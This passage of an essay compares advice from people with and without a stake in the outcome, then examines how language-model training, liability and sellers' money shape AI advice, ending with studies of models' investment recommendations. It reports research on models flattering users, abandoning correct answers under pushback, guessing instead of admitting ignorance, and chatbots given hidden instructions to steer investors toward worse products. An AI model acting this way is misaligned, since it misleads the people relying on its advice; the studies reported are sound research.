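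| Option | Deaths per 100 | Survivors with a complication or paralysis per 100 | Physicians choosing it for themselves | Physicians recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery with complications | 16 | 4 | 62.2% | 75.5% |
| Surgery without complications | 20 | 0 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Treating the influenza | 6 | 4 | 37.1% | 51.5% |
| Not treating the influenza | 10 | 0 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

In both cases, physicians were more willing to accept a higher risk of death for themselves than for a patient, by 13 percentage points for the surgery and 14 for the influenza. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time for the surgery, with 242 physicians, and less than 0.1% of the time for the influenza, with 698.

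Calling either answer "cautious" would be misleading, because the first operation carries a lower risk of death and the second a lower risk of complications. For every 100 patients, the first operation leaves four people alive with a complication who would have died after the second. Which operation is better therefore depends on whether the patient would rather live with any one of the complications than die.

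Ubel had used the same pair of operations in an earlier study, *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2006). In a pilot study, 90% of people ranked each of the four complications as better than death. Yet 44 of the 87 people offered the choice of operations picked the deadlier one, and most of those who explained this choice said they wanted to avoid complications. The preference persisted despite several attempts to remove it. When the researchers had people state whether they would rather die or live with each complication before choosing, 49% still picked the deadlier operation.

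Among participants who worked in health care, 39% picked it, close to the 37.8% of physicians who later chose it for themselves. It seems likely that many of those physicians made the same mistake, and that fewer made it when they imagined advising a patient. But nobody asked them to rank the outcomes, so some may truly have preferred death to a colostomy.

The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* reports that Ubel and colleagues call the best choice in both cases debatable. That is fair for the influenza case, because people disagree about whether permanent paralysis is worse than death. The best choice of surgery seems less debatable. If patients share the ranking that nine in ten people gave, the physicians' recommendations were better than their own choices, though too many still recommended the deadlier operation.

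An earlier experiment with members of the public had a similar result. Zikmund-Fisher, Ubel and colleagues asked 2,399 people to decide about a vaccine and chemotherapy. Both carried risks, but doing nothing meant a 10% risk of death. Each participant took the role of a patient, a parent, a doctor or a medical director, according to Patient Care. Ubel told Infection Control Today that people "actually made better decisions for other people than they made for themselves".

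However, the direction of the gap between what people would choose for themselves and what they would recommend varies, even within medicine. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would have accepted for themselves an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of a benefit, and 3% would have recommended it. Among healthy members of the public, 10% were willing to accept it and 21% were willing to recommend it. If distance from the outcome had one fixed effect on judgement, both groups' recommendations should have differed from their own choices in the same direction.

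These surveys also don't separate the effect of having no stake in a decision from the effect of having a different stake. A physician risks a lawsuit when she advises a patient, but not when she chooses her own treatment. Batteux and colleagues cite research in which doctors chose more conservatively for patients because they feared legal consequences. The patients in the surveys were imaginary, so the doctors faced no legal risk, but they may have answered as they would in practice.

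Timothy Quill, a palliative care specialist who wrote an editorial on Ubel's study, told American Medical News (2011) that doctors who notice they are recommending something they would not choose for themselves should check their thinking for bias. He also said that a sound recommendation takes into account the patient's concerns and values. Ubel's physicians could not do this, because the questionnaire didn't describe any.

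### Estate agents and physicians as their own clients

Advisers risk nothing when they answer a questionnaire, so what they do with their own property is more convincing evidence. An estate agent advises a seller whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. In the United States the commission has usually been about 6% of the price, and the seller's agent may keep about 1.5% after the buyer's agent and the two firms take their shares. If another ten days on the market would add $10,000 to the price, the seller gains roughly $9,400, while her agent gains $150 and has to hold more viewings.

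Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real estate agents' sales of clients' homes with sales of their own. They used records of nearly 100,000 sales near Chicago, about 3,300 of which were of agents' own homes. After adjusting for each house's features and location, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more, or about $11,000 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

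Levitt and Syverson did not hear what the agents told their clients, and agents may own houses that are better in ways that do not appear in the records. But the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which better houses alone would not explain. The agent is in much the same position as the adviser with a 1% share who will not spend a day investigating his client's project.

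*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, 2016) compared births to mothers who were physicians with births to comparable mothers who were not. The physician mothers were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, and only about a quarter of the gap arose because they went to different doctors and hospitals. A doctor or hospital can often earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and most patients cannot judge whether they need the operation. Where doctors had a financial reason to operate, other mothers had more caesareans, but the incentive made little difference to physician mothers. Physician mothers also had better health outcomes.

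Here the doctor had the same stake in the advice whoever the patient was, but one group of patients could tell whether the advice was good. A conflict of interest seems to mostly harm people who cannot check the advice they get, so informing clients better can be a remedy even if the adviser's incentives stay the same.

Advisers' own choices are still an imperfect guide to what they believe. *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers (2026)* surveyed 390 health workers in China, of whom only 22.3% had a flu vaccination every year. Of the 90 who had never had one, 51 said they forgot, 21 said it was too expensive, and only 13 thought the vaccine did not work. A nurse who recommends the vaccine but skips it herself may be sincere, and her patients would do better to get vaccinated than to skip it as she does.

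### Financial advisers who believed their own advice

Critics of financial advisers often assume that advisers sell expensive funds against their own better judgment because these funds pay higher commissions. If so, advisers should avoid such funds when they invest their own savings. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tests this with Canadian data on the personal portfolios of advisers as well as those of their clients. *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance*, CXO Advisory's summary of a 2017 draft, puts the sample at 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013.

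Most of the advisers invested the way they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. After fees, both they and their clients trailed a risk-adjusted benchmark by about 3% a year. Most of this shortfall came from fees. According to CXO Advisory, the advisers trailed the benchmark by 0.68% a year before fees, while their clients beat it by 0.14%.

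Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers who left the industry went on investing in the same way. If they had owned such funds just to help sell them, so that they could truthfully tell clients they had bought them too, we would expect them to sell their holdings after leaving.

*Costly Financial Advice (2015)*, an early draft, reports that advisers sometimes acted on conflicts of interest by making trades that served only themselves. But differences in advisers' beliefs about investing explained most of the large variation in how much they earned from their clients.

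The companies that employ advisers may still have a conflict of interest. A firm that earns its money from fees benefits from hiring advisers who sincerely believe in costly funds, because they will recommend those funds without lying. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not show that firms selected advisers this way, but their findings are compatible with it. If firms did this, an investigator who looked only for dishonest advisers would find few.

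Advisers who recommend what they would choose for themselves can still give bad advice. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisers steered clients into similar portfolios whatever the clients' risk tolerance or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's, even after accounting for the client's characteristics. The advisers did persuade clients to take more risk, which raised their expected returns. But a woman about to retire and a man of thirty should rarely hold the same investments, and an adviser who puts both into his own favourite funds has not considered what either of them needs.

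### What a stake corrects

Levitt and Syverson's estate agents worked harder when they kept the whole price of the house. In Pollmann and colleagues' experiment, accountability removed the extra risk people took with someone else's money. A stake in the outcome can evidently correct advice when the adviser knows what is best, or could easily find out, but lacks a reason to act on it. It can also stop an adviser from steering the client towards a choice that pays him a commission, if he has more to lose from a bad result than to gain from the commission.

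The Canadian advisers held on to their beliefs even though they bore the full cost of them in their own savings. A rule against conflicts of interest would also have changed little for advisers who already followed their own advice.

The Canadian advisers' case also bears on Taleb and Sandis's argument that exposure filters out the incompetent, as crashes do with bad drivers. Someone who falls 3% a year behind the benchmark for fourteen years ends up with about 35% less than he could have had. The loss is large but gradual, and his account may still grow in a rising market. No sudden loss alerts him to his mistake, and no bankruptcy forces him out of the profession. People learn from having a stake only if they can see what their choices cost them, and the Canadian advisers would have had to compare their returns with those of a portfolio they never held.

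Taleb and Sandis could accept all of this, because they hold only that a stake is necessary. The surgery case is harder to reconcile with their view, because physicians' choices came closer to what most people say they want when someone else was the patient. The choice was hypothetical and concerned only one operation, and the physicians had spent their careers in a profession that holds doctors responsible. Still, they judged better without a personal stake in the result, apparently because the complications frightened them less.

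The wrong kind of stake can keep an adviser's good judgement from helping the client. Andreas Hackethal and colleagues (2018), in *Client Involvement in Expert Advice*, studied clients' portfolios and the minutes of 17,000 meetings between those clients and their financial advisers. When clients were passive, advisers recommended their usual expensive but well-diversified funds. When clients arrived with ideas of their own, advisers often went along with them, and those clients ended up with less diversified portfolios and lower returns for the risk they took. Hackethal and colleagues compare this to doctors who prescribe antibiotics because a patient insists.

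These advisers had a better answer available but did not hold to it, presumably because they wanted to keep the client. That gave them a stake in how she felt at the end of the meeting, not in how her savings did over the next ten years. If they had shared her losses, they would have had a reason to argue with her. Sharing losses would not have helped the Canadian advisers' clients, because those advisers had mistaken beliefs about funds that someone needed to correct.

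The advisers in the Canadian study had savings of their own, so researchers could distinguish sincere error from self-serving advice by comparing what the advisers recommended with how they invested. A language model has no savings and no body, so researchers cannot make the same comparison. They have to look at what its training rewarded and measure the quality of its advice directly.

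## What does training reward in place of the outcome?

A language model has no stake in the bakery, but training still makes some answers more likely than others. Developers reward answers that people like and answers that match an answer key. Developers also have their own interests, since bad advice can bring lawsuits and some advice can bring in revenue from sellers. All of these can influence what a model recommends, and none depends on whether the bakery survives.

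### Approval before the result is known

Suppose the woman sees two answers. One encourages her to invest and explains how to draw up an agreement with her friend. The other warns that she would be putting most of the family's savings into one small business, and asks to see the lease and the accounts. When she rates them at the end of the conversation, she can judge whether each answer is clear, polite and close to what she hoped to hear, but not whether its forecast is right, because a hopeful forecast reads equally well either way. The second answer loses marks for disappointing her and can't gain any for accuracy, because the result won't be known for two years.

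Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Developers usually fit the model of raters' preferences so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters choose the encouraging answer 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal balance between the two is

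new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave both answers equally often, it will now give the encouraging one 88% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal and developers can choose a larger β, but a narrow majority of raters can still produce a strong habit.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. In the human ratings the researchers examined, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes picked a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.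 *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites later work in which models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked only "are you sure?"

OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update contained other changes too, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

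### How far raters are responsible

Raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the agreement was with users who were right.

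Mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, which matter for personal advice, are an exception to the average. When a user made one, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The paid workers favoured it by only 3.4, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Higher stakes increased the preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points to 16.3, but reduced it among the paid workers, from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people reward agreement more readily in their own affairs than when they are playing a part. If so, having something at stake made these raters worse judges, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

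Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on criteria favouring the opposite values. The researchers picked the twenty values because they were likely to cause trouble, so the result shows only that well-meant criteria can have this effect.

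Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) pose a more radical challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes between pretraining and preference training. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores on every test were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

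Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters' approval may still have influenced the small models indirectly, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Their finding matters mainly for the remedy, since a developer who corrected only the ratings would have left most of these models' sycophancy in place. It doesn't help the woman with the bakery, because a model that imitates agreeable answers learns no more about how bakeries fare than one rewarded for giving them.

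### Agreement under pressure

Current models still give in to users who insist. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a model played a user who sends five messages and keeps pressing for the answer he wants. Over 390 scenarios, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2%, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, GLM 5.3 in 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The failures nearly always came after the first reply, so a user who asks once and stops may get more independent advice than one who argues.

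Sycophancy is rarer in ordinary use than in the researchers' tests, for which they chose scenarios likely to provoke it. Anthropic found it in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they did not. They pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude gets only one person's account of a quarrel. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that models tended to validate users more in personal conflicts than in workplace ones.

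Giving a model more information about the user can also make it more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot that keeps information about its users might eventually get reports of how its advice turned out, but until then that information could make it more agreeable.

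Developers can easily reduce sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4%. The instruction also made most models colder. In scenarios that tested whether a model responded properly to what users had shared about themselves, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth avoided most of this side effect, although the researchers had tuned it to their own test.

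### What users approve of

A developer that makes its model more independent may receive lower ratings for it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. About 200 participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test, the researchers pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The version instructed to be objective was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one.

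Participants nevertheless found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. They may not have been mistaken about their own interests, since they had nothing to lose from a bad answer and the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases where Claude might weaken a user's judgement by confirming a false belief, delivering a moral verdict that the user should reach herself, or taking over a personal decision. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases of all three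 kinds included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and below 1% for software.

Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by endorsing what they already believed, or by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer, than by inventing facts, which was rare. In other conversations it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

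Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to weaken users' judgement received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share fell well below average where the transcript showed that users had already acted against their own values or adopted a moral verdict that was not really theirs. Many of these users expressed regret, and some said "It wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most showed no sign of having discovered the mistake.

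Approval fell when users had learned the result and disliked it. This is about the best evidence from real use that immediate feedback misses harm, and it is why researchers have experimented with hindsight feedback. But it is only a correlation. People who rate conversations are unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Developers can train on signals other than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of picks that did this, so the preference model neither rewarded such answers, as users apparently did, nor penalised them.

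Rewarding approval therefore pushes advice towards whatever the user already favours. A model trained this way overstates an investment's prospects to someone eager to invest, but it could also understate them to someone who wants reassurance about turning it down.

### Marks for a lucky guess

Training that rewards correct answers instead of popular ones can still make a model agree more with users' opinions. In OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers raised this agreement by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 from preference training.

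Marking schemes also create a bias toward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues compare models to students sitting an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining inevitably leaves a model with errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, and that this kind of marking then trains it to state guesses as fact.

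"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. A fixed threshold still ignores how much harm a mistake would do, since the same confidence may be ample for choosing a wine but reckless for choosing a dose of medicine.

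Models vary widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it reports the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

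These rates measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that can answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses at 59% of the rest makes about six mistakes, while one that can answer only 40 and guesses at 4% of the rest makes two or three. But the guess rate is the figure that matters to a user whose question the model can't answer. Google's low rates also suggest that guessing is avoidable, though they don't show how Google avoided it.

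The claim that the habit carries over from factual questions to advice is an inference. Sharma and colleagues found false precision in real conversations, which is consistent with the claim, but users may just like precise answers, and then approval would explain the false precision equally well. If the habit does carry over, it pushes advice towards a definite verdict, so the model recommends that the woman invest or not invest when it should have requested the lease.

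### The developer's fear of blame

The theory of reputation implies that developers who fear lawsuits and bad press have a reason to train their models to add disclaimers, refer people to professionals or refuse to answer. But there is little evidence that fear of lawsuits shapes everyday advice.

Companies have changed their products soon after being sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the following week the company announced parental controls. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but it had also received heavy press coverage, and OpenAI may have been worried about its reputation or other teenagers' safety. The controls did not address ordinary medical or financial questions.

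OpenAI's revised usage policies of autumn 2025 did not change how ChatGPT behaved, according to Karan Singhal, who led the company's work on health. Many people had read the policies as a ban on medical and legal advice because they ruled out tailored advice that requires a licence unless a professional was involved, but Singhal said the terms were not new.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sonali Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in just under 1% in 2025. If fear of liability were the main influence on medical answers, disclaimers would probably have become more common as chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users. They may have declined because developers grew more confident in their models or because users disliked the warnings.

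Referrals are more ambiguous. According to Anthropic, Claude recommends human guidance on high-stakes questions. This protects the company whether or not the user can afford that help. But a conscientious adviser might say the same, so readers can't tell the motive from the wording alone.

Lawsuits can also give a developer reason to make its model contradict users more. Yang and colleagues mention suits against OpenAI that followed cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Where the risk of being sued has an effect, it probably steers advice away from harms that a court could trace to a chatbot, such as a fatal overdose.

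### A commission paid to someone else

A company that takes money from sellers has the same conflict of interest as the broker, even though its model earns nothing. The company can act on that interest without retraining the model by adding instructions that users never see.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how well this works. In their experiment at the University of Bayreuth, each investor received 100 units of play money, convertible into pounds, in each of six periods. Investors decided how much to put into an index fund every time, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. If x is the amount invested each period, the final value is proportional to

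(x − 2) × 0.91 with A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B

so A is better below about 67 units and B above it, whatever the index does. Someone who invests 45 units does 3% better with A, and someone who invests 100 does 2% better with B. The choice has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk, but most people cannot see it at a glance.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that had secret instructions to promote one randomly picked provider. Another group consulted a fellow participant, who promoted one provider and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

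| Adviser | Investors choosing the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human with a bonus | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the researchers simply asked the chatbot which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it did not lack competence. It also had nothing to gain, yet it steered investors towards the worse choice more effectively than people working for a bonus. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its more persuasive arguments. Human reluctance to mislead seems a less likely explanation, because people and chatbots made clear recommendations at similar rates. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the human advisers described themselves as professionals.

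Disclosure did not protect investors. Those who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but not which choice would pay it. They followed the advice just as often. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from Salvi and colleagues (2026), who found that persuasive chatbots led people to choose more sponsored products and that labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that commercial incentives can lead models to favour expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

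In all of these studies the researchers introduced the commercial interest themselves, so the studies show what companies could do, but not whether they are doing it. Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, report an experiment that also included chatbots without such instructions. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote expensive items spent over a euro more than those who used ordinary search, on products with no better ratings.

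Users of the standard ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than the search group, though the difference was smaller. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search usually puts best-sellers first. The researchers had not told these chatbots to increase spending, so a ban on paid recommendations might not remove that bias.

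## Do language models recommend more financial risk than human advisers do?

Financial advice is easier to compare than most advice because much of it can be reduced to one number, the share of a person's savings to put in stocks. Stocks have earned more than bonds or bank deposits over long periods, but they can lose much of their value in a single year, so a higher share means more risk. In the most direct comparison, most models recommended a lower share than human advisers did, the opposite of what we would expect if having nothing to lose made an adviser reckless with other people's money. The larger difference between models and human advisers is in how they arrive at the number.

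### Lifetimes of following a model's advice

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write to a chatbot about their finances in their own words. Each wrote one message describing their situation, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation gave every person the messages of a respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the figures changed to match the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answered, a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulation drew that year's pay, job losses and investment returns at random.

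One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 before tax and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping three to six months of essential expenses in a savings account and investing perhaps 15% to 25% of income. A smaller model converted this advice into spending $44,378 over the year, adding $5,400 to safe assets and putting $12,445 into stock funds.

Survey respondents held about 30% of their savings in stocks on average, and a third held none. The simulated people held about 65%, and nearly all of them owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20% of respondents in every age group had less than that. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave very similar advice.

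GPT-5.2 therefore recommends considerably more risk than people take on their own, but the advice is not reckless. Choukhmane and colleagues judged it against life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending and risk over a lifetime. The theory favours widespread stock ownership, with smaller holdings later in life, and the simulated share in stocks did fall after the age of about 45. The researchers also calculated how much a person would have to dislike risk to choose what GPT-5.2 recommended, and the result was within the usual range.

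A model trained to please users might have endorsed whatever they were already doing. In Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026), Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, says it was not obvious that the advice would be good, because models' training "has nothing to do with that objective." He thinks the bias towards saving may come from the models' training text, much of which says people save too little.

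When the researchers applied one round of advice to what respondents actually owned, the average share in stocks rose by only about 5 percentage points, much less than it would over a lifetime of advice. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend where to put new savings and to leave existing investments alone, so after a stock market boom, someone who followed its advice could end up with a larger share in stocks than it had ever recommended.

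The advice was worse after a misfortune. When a simulated person lost a job and about half of their income, the recommended spending also fell by about half, even if they had ample savings. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that leaves many people spending less than they could afford. Taken literally, the advice suits somebody who values a dollar of spending next year more than a dollar this year. The researchers wrote a detailed prompt that corrected much of this, but the model still did not rebalance existing investments.

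Simulated people also ended up with 4% to 6% less wealth at age 60 when the messages came from women, from people who had missed a question on a financial literacy test, or from people who had not used AI for financial advice. The first two groups ended up with less mainly because they held a smaller share in stocks, which also meant they took less risk. The third group received advice to save less, which is harder to defend as caution.

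To find out why women's messages led to lower recommended stock holdings, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, the recommended share in diversified stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled as women's than for men's messages labelled as men's. About two-thirds of the difference came from what the women had written, and the rest came from the label alone.

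These results come from a simulation that is based on past US returns and assumes people follow the advice exactly. Real users may ignore the advice or abandon it when the market falls.

### Models compared with professional advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe, and then to ChatGPT and Gemini. For each client, the adviser or model chose one of seven portfolios, numbered from the safest to the riskiest. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. ChatGPT's was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower, so both models recommended less risk on average.

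King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises the published version of the study, which covers nine models. Most recommended safer portfolios than the human advisers did, but some of the newer ones recommended riskier portfolios, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the human pattern. The most cautious model's portfolio would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years (about 3.2% a year), while the average human recommendation would have produced £230,700 (about 4.3% a year). A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of that advantage, leaving the client with £190,300.

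Baeckström and Matkovskyy think the models' caution is mostly wasted, because on their ten-year assumptions the safer portfolios are hardly less volatile than the riskier ones. That reasoning suits wealthy clients who can leave their money alone for a decade, but not someone who may have to sell in a bad year. The human advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the gap between their advice and the models' may reflect changes in the markets.

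An average can hide large differences between clients. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Matthias Rumpf and colleagues compared a model's advice with that of professional and lay advisers. The model's advice responded about three times as strongly as the advisers' to clients' declared risk tolerance. Suppose a human adviser and a model both recommend 50% in stocks to a client in the middle of a risk scale, and for each step along the scale the human changes this by 5 percentage points and the model by 15. A client two steps up will hear 60% from the human and 80% from the model, while a client two steps down will hear 40% and 20%. The model recommends more risk than the human to the first client and less to the second, so a study's average depends on which clients it includes.

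This appears to conflict with Baeckström and Matkovskyy's finding that most models responded less than human advisers to differences between clients. But their client descriptions gave circumstances such as age, wealth, income and lifestyle, and the adviser had to judge the client's attitude to risk from them. Models may respond strongly to a stated attitude and weakly to one they have to infer.

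### One client, two answers

Relying heavily on people's stated attitude to risk can do harm because their answers often change. Bakshi and colleagues used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale from none to substantial. In 2009, 41% of them chose a different level than they had in 2007.

The researchers then took 800 of these households and asked seven models what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping age, education, income and wealth the same. For the first 200 households, they also repeated requests to see how much the advice varied by chance. The table gives the average change in the recommended share, in percentage points.

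| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

A household with $100,000 could therefore get advice to hold $30,000 more or less in stocks because someone ticked a different box. The financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But a separate study repeated its risk question after six months without a crisis, and the change in answers moved the advice by about as much, 11 to 18 points on average. People under 40 got the least stable advice because they changed their answers more often than older people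 and the models' advice shifted more when they did.

Bakshi and colleagues next described 100 households to each model eleven times, changing only the client's willingness to take risk on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth. Survey data from 2022 imply that the actual holdings of similar households vary far less, from 26% to 37% in stocks across the whole scale.

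Some movement is right, since a client's attitude should affect the advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. The best estimate of the attitude then lies between the answer and what the client's circumstances predict:

estimate = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which the researchers measure by the correlation between the two surveys (0.47). R² is the share of the variation in answers that people's circumstances explain (0.21). These values make λ about 0.33. If a client's circumstances predict a 2 on the four-level scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

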